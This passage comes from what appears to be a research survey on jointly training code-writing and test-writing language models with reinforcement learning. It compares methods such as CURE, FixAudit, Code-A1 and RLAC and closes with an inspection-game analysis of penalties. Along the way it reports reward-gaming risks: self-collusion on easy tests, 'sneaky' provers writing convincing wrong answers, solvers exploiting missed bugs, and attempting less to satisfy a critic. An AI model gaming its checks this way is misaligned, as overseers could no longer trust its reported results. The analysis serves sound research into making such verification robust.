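The reward that gave no credit for finding a bug had a slightly higher average effective detection than the others. It made the model choose safer inputs, which exposed bugs in fewer programs, but the model answered enough of them correctly to make up the difference. Rewarding potential detection preserved the more revealing inputs but led to more wrong answers. The differences in the last column are too small to rank the rewards, since individual runs with the same reward differed by up to 2.9 points. With 25 more steps, the third reward reached 25.3% potential and 14.2%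 effective detection, although the researchers chose that stopping point partly based on results on the same 142 tasks.

A lower rate of correct answers could mean that the model had become worse at working them out or that it was choosing harder inputs. To find out, the researchers had all three trained models answer the inputs that each had chosen. Answers to the second model's inputs were on average 3.8 points less accurate than answers to the first model's, but on identical inputs the second model was slightly more accurate than the first. The harder inputs therefore explain the drop between those two rewards. The third model may also have become slightly worse at answering.

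The inputs that could expose the most wrong programs were the hardest for the model to answer correctly. After 50 training steps with the third reward, the model wrote 27 inputs that could each expose more than half of a task's wrong programs, but it gave the correct output for only 3 of them.

This loss may matter less for stronger models. An online service labelled GPT-5.6 lost only about 4% of its potential detections, with a potential detection rate of 40.2% and an effective rate of 38.6%. Liang and colleagues reached it through a third party and couldn't confirm which model it was. It may also have reasoned at length before answering, while the 9-billion-parameter model ran with reasoning switched off. Its main limit was finding revealing inputs, since none of its five inputs exposed a bug in about 60% of the wrong programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, lost nearly half of its potential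 detections.

### Finding harder programs to practise on

An auditor that practises on a fixed set of wrong programs may learn to expose those bugs and then stop improving. *ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) keeps replacing the programs. Each time the auditor writes a test, GPT-4o-mini writes several new programs for the same task. The system looks for one that passes the auditor's test but fails the human-written tests, and uses it as the next target. GPT-4o-mini receives only the task and doesn't deliberately write bugs, so its mistakes are natural.

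Sampling programs takes a lot of compute, so in ATGen's adaptive mode the system searches for a replacement only when the auditor can already expose the bug in the current target program. It found a suitable replacement only 17% of the time with up to ten attempts, and 24% of the time with thirty.

ATGen also handles the rarity of rewards differently from TCS. It gives the auditor separate, equally weighted rewards for a correct expected output, for exposing the bug and for using the right format. The auditor can earn the reward for exposing the bug only if the expected output is correct. A test with a correct expected output therefore earns a reward even if it doesn't expose the bug, without a separate first stage.

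Li and colleagues tested the auditors on 911 wrong programs. The last column shows how often one test was both sound and revealing.

| Auditor (7 billion parameters) | Correct expected outputs | Sound and revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5 | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| Trained on worked examples, as in Prasad and colleagues | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed programs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
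| ATGen, adaptive mode | 74.4% | 37.0% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and the changing programs added 3 points. ATGen succeeded only 21% of the time on the third of programs whose bugs were hardest to expose.

Changing the reward alone didn't help much. When Li and colleagues rewarded inputs that could expose the bug, even if the model's expected output was wrong, the share of such inputs rose to 63%, from 47% with ATGen's usual reward. But the share of correct expected outputs fell from 66% to 45%, and the share of tests with both a bug-exposing input and a correct expected output stayed at 30%. This matches the later finding that better inputs are of little use if the model can't work out the correct outputs for them.

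Gan and colleagues tried to teach the model correct expected outputs directly. When a test has a revealing input but a wrong expected output, their method runs the reference solution to get the right one. It then shows this output to a copy of the model and trains the original to reason more like the copy. On one benchmark, adding this step to ordinary GRPO raised the share of tests that were correct and exposed a bug from 25.2% to 28.4%. Their full method did best on TestCase-Eval, a harder benchmark, but a single test from it still exposed only 11.4% of bugs, compared with 9.2% for ATGen.

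### Tasks with no reference solution

All these methods need a trusted reference solution and a set of wrong programs for training. The wrong programs are easier to get, since they can be a solver's failed attempts or copies of the reference solution with deliberate errors. *Ockhamareto* (2026) gives 80% of the reward for tests that expose altered versions of the reference solution and 20% for tests that the original passes.

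The reference solution is harder to replace. Without one, a failed test doesn't show whether the program or the test was wrong. A good official test suite can help identify wrong programs, but it doesn't contain the correct output for a new input that the auditor invents. In their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note that some methods don't use reference code but still depend on trusted tests during training.

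Once trained, an auditor can write tests for a new task without a reference solution, but nothing then confirms that its expected outputs are correct. Suppose ATGen's auditor writes one test for each of 1,000 programs, 50 of which are wrong, and is as accurate as it was in the experiment. For about 18 of the wrong programs, it would write a test that has the correct expected output and exposes a bug. But it would also give wrong expected outputs for about 243 of the 950 correct programs, making each of them appear to have a bug.

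Prasad and colleagues reduce such errors by having the model answer each input eight times. They keep the most common answer and discard the test if too few answers agree. When they used the tests to repair wrong programs, 37.5% of repairs succeeded with voting and 26.2% without it. However, voting can't remove a mistake the model makes consistently.

*ZeroCoder* (2026) removes the reference solution from training as well. One model writes several programs and several tests for each task, and learns from which programs pass which tests. The model can therefore train on tasks with neither trusted solutions nor known wrong programs, but its reward depends on agreement between the programs and the tests. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) notes that tests a model writes for itself can share its blind spots, so training may reward the shared mistakes.

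## Training the code writer and the auditor together

Most of the auditors described so far learned from programs written by a fixed solver. In practice the solver is often in training too, and as it improves, its remaining mistakes stop resembling the ones the auditor learned from. Several groups therefore train both. Their designs differ mainly in how finding a bug affects each model's reward. In a cooperative design, the solver loses no reward when the auditor finds a bug, and the discovery may help it repair the program. In an adversarial design, the auditor gains reward and the solver loses it.

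### Why a fixed auditor goes stale

Suppose a solver writes 100 programs and 20 are wrong. Twelve fail to handle an edge of the input, as the lantern program does, and eight contain a subtler mistake. An auditor that catches 90% of the edge mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones will catch 58% of the wrong programs. Now suppose training removes ten of the edge mistakes and none of the subtle ones. The same auditor will catch only 26% of the ten wrong programs that remain. Its catch rate for each kind of mistake hasn't changed, but eight of the ten remaining mistakes are now the subtle kind it usually misses.

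The problem gets worse if the code writer's reward depends on the auditor's verdict. A program whose bug the auditor misses then gets the same reward as a correct one, so training makes such programs more likely.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, paired a 7-billion-parameter solver with a critic that wrote tests for its programs. They froze the critic in one run and kept training it in another. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Some of the drop could be because a better solver makes fewer errors, but the trained critic also faced an improving solver. The frozen critic's tests had become small variations on earlier ones.

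The solver improved only slightly. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, its score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic (one more task solved) and to 93.3% with the trained critic (three more).

When a model writes its own tests, its test writing can also fail to keep up with its program writing. Xu and colleagues trained a small model only to write programs, and its single-attempt score on LiveCodeBench rose from 14.4% to 18.5%. But when its own tests were used to choose among its programs, the score fell from 22.0% before training to 21.1% after.

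### One model as coder and tester

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method that trains a single model to write both code and unit tests. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on every test. The model writes the tests from the task description alone, without seeing the programs.

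CURE needs trusted tests but not a reference solution. A program earns more reward the more trusted tests it passes, and counts as correct if it passes them all. The tester's discoveries don't affect the program's reward, so the two roles aren't opponents.

The reward for a generated test depends on how well it separates the correct programs from the wrong ones. If every correct program passes, the test earns one point for each wrong program that fails. If any correct program fails, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes. With 4 correct programs and 12 wrong ones, the rule gives these results:

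| Generated test | Reward |
|---|---|
| All 4 correct programs pass and 9 wrong ones fail | +9 |
| All 16 programs pass | 0 |
| A correct program fails and 3 wrong ones pass | −3 |
| All 16 programs fail | 0 |

The rule comes from an analysis of how to choose the best program by counting the tests each one passes. Let *t* be the share of generated tests with a correct expected output, *m* the chance that a wrong program passes such a test, and *b* the chance that it passes a test with an incorrect expected output. With enough independent tests, a correct program will outscore a wrong one if

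*t*(1 − *m*) − (1 − *t*)*b* > 0

An incorrect test does harm only when a wrong program passes it, because the correct program fails it in any case.

Wang, Yang and colleagues used about 4,500 contest problems to train three models: two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons at length before answering. The table shows their results averaged over five benchmarks. For the last column, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, then submits the program that passes the most tests.

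| Model | Correct expected outputs | Correct on one attempt | Correct after choosing with its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before → after | 27% → 60% | 30% → 35% | 37% → 46% |
| 14B, before → after | 40% → 83% | 36% → 42% | 45% → 54% |
| 4B reasoning model, before → after | 52% → 79% | 63% → 65% | 69% → 71% |

The reasoning model's tests became much more accurate, but its programs improved by less than two points. Training a 14-billion-parameter model with rewards from these tests improved it about as much as training it with rewards from trusted tests.

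A weakness of CURE's tester is that it never sees the code. Tang and colleagues, who took the lantern program from CURE's output, point out that such a tester has no way to target the missing left end of the street. It could write the right test only by luck. And if all 16 programs share the mistake, choosing among them can't help.

### A critic judged by the repair

An auditor's reward can also depend on the solver's next attempt. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL this way in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. The critic reads a program without running it, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The solver then revises the program, and the critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes all the task's tests and 0 otherwise.

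The researchers kept the solver, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, fixed and trained only the critic, which started as a copy of the solver. The critic first wrote critiques while it could see the test results, and the researchers trained it to produce the same critiques without seeing them. They then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They had also tried PPO, an older method, but it relies on a second model to estimate how good a critique is, and those estimates were noisy enough to make training unstable.

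The table shows results for one round of revision on CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems. The last two columns are shares of all programs.

| Critic | Correct programs | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After imitating critiques | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

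Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with. The untrained critic's advice broke nearly a quarter of those, while the fully trained critic's advice broke about one in nine. After five rounds with the trained critic, 16.2% of programs were correct. The critic also helped a stronger solver, GPT-4o, which rose from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds. The gains were much smaller on easier tasks. On MBPP+, five rounds raised the original solver's score by less than one percentage point.

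This reward doesn't check whether the critic found the actual bug. A vague or mistaken critique earns a reward of 1 if the solver then happens to write a correct program. Revised programs were less similar to the originals after the trained critic's feedback than after self-criticism. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of revised programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% before revision. CTRL is therefore better evidence about repairing code than about reporting faults accurately.

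Learning to judge programs can help a model write them, but it doesn't replace practice at writing them. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on both tasks scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training only on critiques did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### FixAudit's cycle of testing and repair

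FixAudit combines a tester that reads the program with a solver that repairs it. One 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, plays both the Auditor and the Fixer. Tang and colleagues trained it on 6,981 contest problems in four stages:

1. **Predicting outputs:** The model learns from worked examples to predict what a given program will output, and to work out the correct output from the task description alone. The Fixer needs to trace a program's behaviour, and the Auditor needs correct expected outputs.
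2. **First repair:** The Fixer receives a wrong program and a public test that it fails. It earns 1 if the repaired program passes that test and still passes every test that the original passed. Otherwise it earns 0.
3. **Auditing:** The Auditor reads the repaired program and writes a test, with an expected output, meant to expose any bug that remains.
4. **Second repair:** The Fixer receives the repaired program and the Auditor's test, and tries again.

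The second stage's rule against breaking anything applies to both the public tests and the hidden tests, which the Fixer never sees. If a repair makes the lantern program account for the left end of the street but stop accounting for the gaps between lanterns, it gets no reward.

The Auditor's reward extends the sound-and-revealing rule from the previous section. An unsound test earns 0. A sound test earns

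0.5 × (1 if it exposes the target program) + 0.5 × (number of other repairs it exposes)

The other repairs are a pool of alternative programs that the Fixer wrote for the same task. The pool gives the Auditor more chances to get a reward and favours tests for common mistakes. As written, the formula gives a higher reward for exposing two programs in the pool than for exposing only the target.

In the fourth stage, the Fixer doesn't have to pass the Auditor's test, because its expected output might be wrong. The test is only a hint. The reward comes from the hidden tests, and is 0 if the new repair breaks any test that the program passed before. Otherwise it is

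min(1, 0.1 × number of newly passed tests) + (1 if every hidden test passes)

If a program passes 10 of 15 hidden tests, a repair that passes three more and breaks none receives a reward of 0.3, and one that passes all 15 receives 1.5.

In one case, a program had to find the whole number closest to *X* that isn't on a list of excluded numbers, choosing the smaller number in a tie. The first repair passed every public test but considered only numbers above 0. The Auditor identified this condition and proposed a test with *X* = 1 and 1 excluded, for which the correct answer is 0 but the program printed 2. After the Fixer changed "greater than 0" to "at least 0", the program passed all 15 hidden tests, up from 13.

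Tang and colleagues retrained CURE on the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same problems. They allowed CURE, FixAudit and Specine (a method that rewrites the task description) up to 20 model calls per problem. The table shows the average share of problems solved across four contest benchmarks, and its lower half shows the results for FixAudit with one part removed or changed at a time.

| Method | Problems solved |
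|---|---|
| Base model, one attempt | 13.4% |
| CURE | 23.1% |
| Specine | 24.3% |
| **FixAudit** | **34.7%** |
| Only the first repair stage, repeated | 26.3% |
| No training in predicting outputs | 27.6% |
| Auditor can't read the program | 30.0% |
| Fixer must pass the Auditor's test | 31.1% |
| Auditor's tests don't help choose the final program | 32.2% |
| No pool of other repairs | 32.3% |

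FixAudit also beat the 32-billion-parameter version of its base model, which solved 25.2%, but that model had only one attempt. Letting the Auditor read the program accounts for 4.7 points. FixAudit stayed well ahead of CURE even when the Auditor couldn't see the program, so much of its advantage comes from repairing programs instead of starting again.

When several programs pass the public tests in the evaluation, FixAudit submits the one that passes the most "valid" Auditor tests. The paper defines validity by comparison with a reference solution, which a user wouldn't have, and doesn't explain how the system would determine validity without one. The result without this selection step, 32.2%, is a safer estimate of performance in ordinary use.

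The Auditor's tests work better as hints because many of them are wrong. Of the 1,039 tests that the researchers could check on the APPS benchmark, 134 were sound and revealing, while 254 had a wrong expected output. On the harder CodeContests problems, 173 of 541 were sound and revealing and 158 were wrong. A Fixer that treated every test as correct would often damage a program to make it pass a wrong test.

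### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a forerunner of the adversarial designs, a game in which a prover writes solutions to grade-school maths problems and a verifier judges whether they are correct. In its helpful role, the prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts a correct solution, and in its sneaky role, when the verifier accepts a wrong one.

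The sneaky prover supplies convincing mistakes for the verifier to learn from, which in programming would be deliberate silent failures. Only the sneaky prover loses when the verifier catches a mistake. The helpful prover learns to write solutions that are easy to check. This was the paper's main aim, because it found a tension between solving problems well and writing solutions that people can judge.

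### Code-A1: two models with opposed rewards

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained two separate models, a solver and an auditor, against each other. Both started from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model, at 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters, and trained on 9,688 programming questions. The solver wrote eight programs per question. The auditor read each program and wrote eight sets of five tests for it.

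The system checks the tests against a reference solution. If a test's expected output is wrong, the system corrects it and still uses the test to judge the solver, but the auditor doesn't get credit for writing a valid test. The system records tests that the solver fails in a "Mistake Book" for that question. A test's count rises each time the solver fails it again and falls each time the solver passes it. The system removes the test when its count reaches zero.

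Once the book contains tests for a question, the rewards are:

- **Solver:** (old pass rate + new pass rate) / 2
- **Auditor:** 0.5 × share of valid tests + 0.5 × (old pass rate − new pass rate + 1) / 2

The old pass rate is the share of Mistake Book tests that the program passes, and the new pass rate is the share of the auditor's new tests that it passes. Suppose a program passes 60% of the old tests, and four of the auditor's five new tests are valid. If the program passes two of the new tests, the solver earns 0.5 and the auditor 0.7. If it passes all five, the solver earns 0.8 and the auditor 0.55.

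Wang, Yan and colleagues compared this with training on the dataset's fixed tests and with "self-play", in which one model writes both programs and tests but can't read the programs when writing the tests. The scores are averages over HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench.

| Solver size | Before training | Fixed tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
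| 3B | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7B | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but its lead over fixed tests was at most one point and shrank to about a third of a point for the largest model. The researchers also scored the auditors by multiplying the accuracy of their tests by the share of deliberately altered programs that the tests caught. At 7 billion parameters, Code-A1's auditor scored 19.7, self-play 19.5 and the untrained model 14.7, so most of the improvement in testing didn't depend on having two models.

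One example shows the kind of bug the auditor learned to find. The task was to list the distinct sets of three numbers that add up to a target. The solver's program could list the same set more than once, yet it passed all the dataset's tests and those the auditor wrote before training. After training, the auditor wrote tests using lists with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

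A new 1.5-billion-parameter solver trained on a fixed set of the auditor's tests scored 56.8%, compared with 57.0% for the full contest, in which the auditor kept adapting. In this experiment, good tests seem to matter more than an auditor that keeps adapting.

### RLAC: naming one likely fault

Since nobody can run every possible test, RLAC has a critic look for the one that the program is most likely to fail. An external validator then decides whether the failure is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the solver, which wrote the program, gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

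In mathematical terms, a program's worst test result equals 1 if it passes everything and 0 if it fails anything. The solver therefore tries to raise the quantity that the critic tries to lower:

max over solvers, min over critics, of the average test result

A real critic misses some bugs, and each time it does, the solver earns a reward for a silent failure. The validator can't prevent this, because it checks only the fault that the critic reports. Only correct programs would earn a reward if the critic found a failing test for every wrong one.

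Wu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,000 problems. The solver wrote eight programs per problem and was trained to favor those that survived the critic over those that didn't. They compared RLAC with two methods that used about 22,000 problems, one with fixed tests and one with a reward model that scored programs without running them.

| Training | Base version | Instruction-following version |
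|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| Reward model | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Fixed tests | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| RLAC | 53.2% | 56.6% |

These scores are averages over several coding benchmarks, and RLAC leads the fixed-test method by less than one point. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the fixed-test method. But running tests on short programs takes little compute, so the reduction in training data is more useful than the reduction in tests.

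RLAC was also used to train models to write short biographies, with a validator checking the facts that the critic flagged as doubtful. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, a 4-billion-parameter model ended up less accurate than before training. When they froze the critic instead, 82.5% of the model's facts were correct, compared with 81.7% when the critic was trained. But the model reached the higher figure by stating fewer facts, an average of 21.5 per biography instead of 26.4, which shows that a solver can satisfy a predictable auditor by attempting less.

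### How joint training goes wrong

Code-A1 uses separate models to avoid what its researchers call self-collusion, in which a model that plays both roles reads its own programs and writes easy tests for them. If such a model writes five easy, valid tests and its program passes them all, it earns a reward of 1 as solver and 0.5 as auditor, assuming the Mistake Book is still empty. If it writes harder tests, of which 60% are valid and the program passes half, it earns 0.5 as solver and 0.55 as auditor. A separate auditor would therefore earn slightly more from the harder tests, but a model that collected both rewards would earn much more from the easy ones.

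The researchers prevented this by hiding the programs from their self-play model. They didn't train a version that could read them, so the danger has been argued for but not measured. It is also unclear how strongly the argument applies under GRPO, which compares tests with other tests and never adds the two rewards together. FixAudit's single model reads its own programs and still writes revealing tests. An easy audit doesn't increase its Fixer's reward, because hidden tests determine that reward.

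A badly chosen reward can produce easy tests without any collusion. When Code-A1's auditor was rewarded only for writing valid tests, it ended up writing trivial ones. The effect was milder in CURE when every test that all the correct programs passed earned a reward of 1. Wrong programs then passed 42.2% of correct tests, compared with 36.5% under CURE's usual reward.

Some tests are impossible to pass because they are unsound, and others are so hard that every program fails them, which leaves GRPO no difference in scores to learn from. Code-A1 reports that removing the credit for validity lowered the small auditor's score from 7.1 to 3.9 and made training erratic. It also reports results for an auditor that wrote only inputs, while the reference solution supplied the outputs. The solver did almost as well, at 56.6%, but the auditor's accuracy on complete tests fell to 11%, below the untrained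 model's 16%, so this auditor is of little use without a reference solution.

A solver that trains only against the latest tests can start repeating old mistakes. Removing the Mistake Book lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter solver's average from 57.0% to 55.8% but barely changed the auditor's score.

Training both models together can be unstable because each model's reward depends on the other, which is also changing. An early weakness in one can therefore distort the other's training. In RLAC's biography experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy first fell from 65.3% to 64.1% because the untrained critic often objected to trivial or correct statements. Accuracy then rose to 88.9% as the critic improved. FixAudit reduces this problem by training its roles one after the other, and leaves simultaneous training to future work.

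### Cooperation or opposition?

None of these studies compares cooperative and adversarial rewards under equal conditions. The methods differ in too many other ways for their scores to settle the question:

| Method | Does a found bug cost the solver? | What trains | Does the auditor read the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | No | One model in both roles | No |
| CTRL | The solver doesn't train | The critic | Yes |
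| FixAudit | No | One model in both roles | Yes |
| Code-A1 | Yes | Two models | Yes |
| RLAC | Yes | Two models | Yes |

FixAudit's comparison with the retrained CURE is fair in its choice of model, data and number of calls, but both methods are cooperative. Code-A1's self-play baseline uses the same opposed rewards as Code-A1 itself. Code-A1 also reports that its 3-billion-parameter solver beat CURE's 7-billion-parameter one, 66.2% to 64.3%, but acknowledges that the two started from different base models. A proper test of opposed rewards would change only whether the solver loses reward when the auditor exposes a bug. Agarwal and colleagues study a related question by varying what a solver and an auditor earn for each joint outcome.

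The experiments support letting the auditor read the program more clearly than they support using separate models. Hiding the program lowered FixAudit's score by 4.7 points and that of Code-A1's smallest solver by 2.0. Without access to the programs, Code-A1's two separate models scored 55.0%, while the single self-play model, also without access, scored 55.9%. Separating the models therefore brought no visible benefit by itself, though the difference is small and the two set-ups also paired programs with tests differently.

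## Why harsher penalties can weaken auditing

Making a solver lose more reward when an auditor catches a wrong program can fail to reduce the number of wrong programs. Agarwal and colleagues use a small game to show why. A harsher penalty may make wrong programs rarer at first, but the rarer they are, the less an auditor gains from looking for them. Training then makes auditing less frequent, so the penalty seldom applies.

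Here, a model has an "incentive" to do something if training on its rewards makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about the rewards.

### What the designer wants

The training designer first decides how much each outcome is worth. In the game, the solver submits a program or abstains, and the auditor then reports a fault or stays silent.

| Outcome | Value to the designer |
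|---|---|
| Correct program, no fault reported | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught by the auditor | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, silent failure | −1.0 |

Agarwal and colleagues care more about the order of these values than their exact sizes, but the sizes affect when submitting a program is better than abstaining. With no auditor, a program that has a probability *p* of being correct is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so submitting it is better only if *p* is above 55%. With an auditor that catches wrong programs more than 73% of the time, submitting even a program that is certain to be wrong is worth more than abstaining. The researchers say they prefer abstention to a wrong attempt, but their values match that preference only when the auditor's catch rate is below 73%.

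The designer's values are separate from the rewards used in training. A reward profile specifies separate rewards for the solver and the auditor, and the designer looks for a profile that leads to valuable outcomes.

### Two incentives that pull against each other

To see how the rewards affect behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues analyse a simpler version without abstention. In this version, an audit always reveals whether the program is correct, but the auditor must decide whether to audit before it knows the answer.

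| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the solver's program is correct | |
| *q* | Probability that the auditor audits it | |
| *R* | Solver's reward for a correct program, or for any program that escapes an audit | 1 |
| *L* | Solver's reward when an audit finds its program wrong | −1 |
| *T* | Temptation: the solver's extra gain from a wrong program | 0.5 |
| *C* | Auditor's reward for catching a wrong program | 1 |
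| *F* | Auditor's cost for auditing a correct program (a false alarm) | 1 |
| *K* | Auditor's cost for any audit | 0.1 |

The temptation *T* represents whatever else in training favours wrong answers. For example, human raters may reward a convincing answer more than an admission of uncertainty.

A correct program earns the solver *R* whether or not the auditor checks it. A wrong one earns *T*, plus *L* if there is an audit and *R* if there isn't, for an average of *T* + *qL* + (1 − *q*)*R*. The difference between the two is the solver's margin, its average gain from being correct:

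solver's margin = *q*(*R* − *L*) − *T*

The auditor earns nothing if it doesn't audit. If it does, it earns *C* when the program is wrong, loses *F* when the program is correct, and pays *K* either way. Its average gain from auditing is

auditor's margin = (1 − *p*)*C* − *pF* − *K* = *C* − *K* − *p*(*C* + *F*)

Training raises each probability when its margin is positive and lowers it when its margin is negative. No state is stable if the solver is always right or always wrong and the auditor checks every program or none. If every program is correct, the auditor's margin is −1.1, so auditing falls to zero. Without audits, the solver's margin is −0.5, so wrong programs become more common. Once every program is wrong, the auditor's margin is 0.9, so auditing increases. If the auditor checks everything, the solver's margin rises to 1.5, so correct programs become more common again.

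The two sides balance only when both margins are zero:

*q* = *T* / (*R* − *L*)  and  *p* = (*C* − *K*) / (*C* + *F*)

This is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides vary their behaviour and neither would gain by changing its own probability alone. In the example, *q* = 0.5/2 = 25% and *p* = 0.9/2 = 45%.

Lowering *L* from −1 to −3 makes the penalty harsher and doubles the gap *R* − *L* to 4, so the audit rate halves to 12.5%. But *L* doesn't appear in the formula for *p*, so the solver is still correct only 45% of the time. To change that, the designer has to change the auditor's payments. The table compares the two approaches, counting an audit of a correct program as a false alarm.

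| Reward profile | Correct programs | Programs audited | Silent failures | Average value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 25% | 41% | −0.04 |
| Harsher penalty for the solver (*L* = −3) | 45% | 12.5% | 48% | −0.07 |
| Larger reward for catches (*C* = 3) | 72.5% | 25% | 21% | 0.32 |

The harsher penalty leaves the number of wrong programs unchanged and lets more of them through.

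Rewarding the auditor more has limits too. The formula assumes that training could make the solver correct 72.5% of the time, but a small model may be unable to solve that many tasks. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be unable to reach some equilibria, whatever their weights.

The paper's appendix also considers audits that give wrong verdicts. Suppose an audit wrongly flags 10% of correct programs as faulty, and the auditor still collects the catch reward for them. With the other payments as in the example, a catch reward above 10 makes auditing worthwhile even if every program is correct. The solver would then always write correct programs and the auditor would always audit, which is wasteful if audits are expensive.

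### The paradox of penalties

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker modelled crime as a rational choice in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. In that model, harsher punishment reduces crime. Tsebelis (1990) objected in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* that the police make choices too. When offenders and police respond to each other, a harsher penalty reduces policing at equilibrium and leaves the crime rate unchanged. To reduce crime, a government would have to change the payoffs of the police.

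Models of this kind are called inspection games. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give a simple version in which the equilibrium rates are

crime rate = inspection cost / inspector's reward for a catch

inspection rate = gain from the crime / punishment

The solver-auditor game gives the same formulas if false alarms don't reduce the auditor's payoff. The share of wrong programs is then *K*/*C*, and the audit rate is still *T*/(*R* − *L*).

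Tsebelis's conclusion drew several objections. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that it fails if the authorities move first by announcing an inspection policy and keeping to it. In the solver-auditor game, if a designer fixed the audit rate at 26%, the solver's margin would be slightly positive and training would favour correct programs. With the harsher penalty, a rate of 13% would be enough, so deterrence would require less auditing. The paradox therefore depends on letting the auditor's own rewards determine how often it audits.

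Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also found that, when both sides move at once, the result holds only for all-or-nothing choices and fairly small changes in payoffs. The solver-auditor game shows why size matters. Lowering *L* from 0.6 to −1 raises the correct share from zero to 45%, because at 0.6 a caught solver would lose only 0.4, less than the temptation of 0.5, and would write wrong programs even if the auditor checked every one. Lowering *L* below −1 has no further effect.

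In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replied with two more models, one of which allowed more than two choices, and both gave the original result. In *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, Franckx (2002) reconciled part of the dispute with a model in which people choose among several levels of compliance and the inspecting agency can't commit to a policy in advance. In this model, a large change in the fines can alter which levels people choose between, while a small one changes only how often the agency inspects.

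Another dispute was over whether the game should have the same players meet many times, as Bianco argued in Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*. As Rauhut and Junker explain the argument, an inspector and a potential offender could then settle into a deal in which one doesn't inspect and the other doesn't offend. Harsher punishment makes such deals easier to sustain, so it can reduce crime. Tsebelis thought them plausible only in small towns where everyone knows the police. A solver and an auditor meet thousands of times in training, but the game's rewards depend only on the current program, so neither player is rewarded for keeping a deal.

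Ordeshook objected to relying on two-player games. In *Crime and Punishment*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that the paradox holds in some games but not others, depending on how a player's payoffs are linked to those of others in a similar position.

### What people did in the laboratory

In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) tested the theory on 196 people. Some could steal money from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the punishment was either 6 or 25 points. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. Each person played 15 rounds at each level of punishment, keeping the same role but meeting different people. One group started with the low punishment and the other with the high. Rauhut and Junker give detailed results from what appears to be the same data.

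The table compares the equilibrium predictions with the results. Each range covers the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| | Predicted | Low punishment first | High punishment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

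Harsher punishment did reduce inspection, but by much less than predicted. It also reduced theft, which the theory says it shouldn't.

In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) raised the inspectors' reward instead, in an experiment with 200 people. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspection rose, although the theory predicts no change. In both experiments, people responded to their opponents' payoffs and to their own.

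Rauhut and Junker suggest that punishment deters people because they aren't fully strategic. In their simulations, players who remembered every past encounter and chose the best response to it matched the equilibrium on average. Harsher punishment reduced theft only when the researchers added randomness to the players' decisions. The simulations fit the experiments best when decisions were about half random. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the result depends on the type of randomness they chose, so this is only one possible explanation.

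In the experiments, inspectors did less, as the theory predicted, but the theory's estimates of how much less were far off. This is a reason not to treat the equilibrium as a forecast, though the experiments can't show how language models would respond.

### Why training may not settle down

Return to the example at equilibrium, with 45% of programs correct and 25% audited, and lower *L* to −3. Training changes both models gradually, so auditing doesn't drop to 12.5% at once:

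1. With auditing still at 25%, the solver's margin is 0.25 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training makes correct programs more common.
2. Suppose they reach 70%. The auditor's margin is now 0.9 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, so auditing declines.
3. Suppose auditing falls to 5%. The solver's margin becomes 0.05 × 4 − 0.5 = −0.3, and wrong programs become more common again.
4. Once fewer than 45% of programs are correct, auditing pays again and the cycle can restart.

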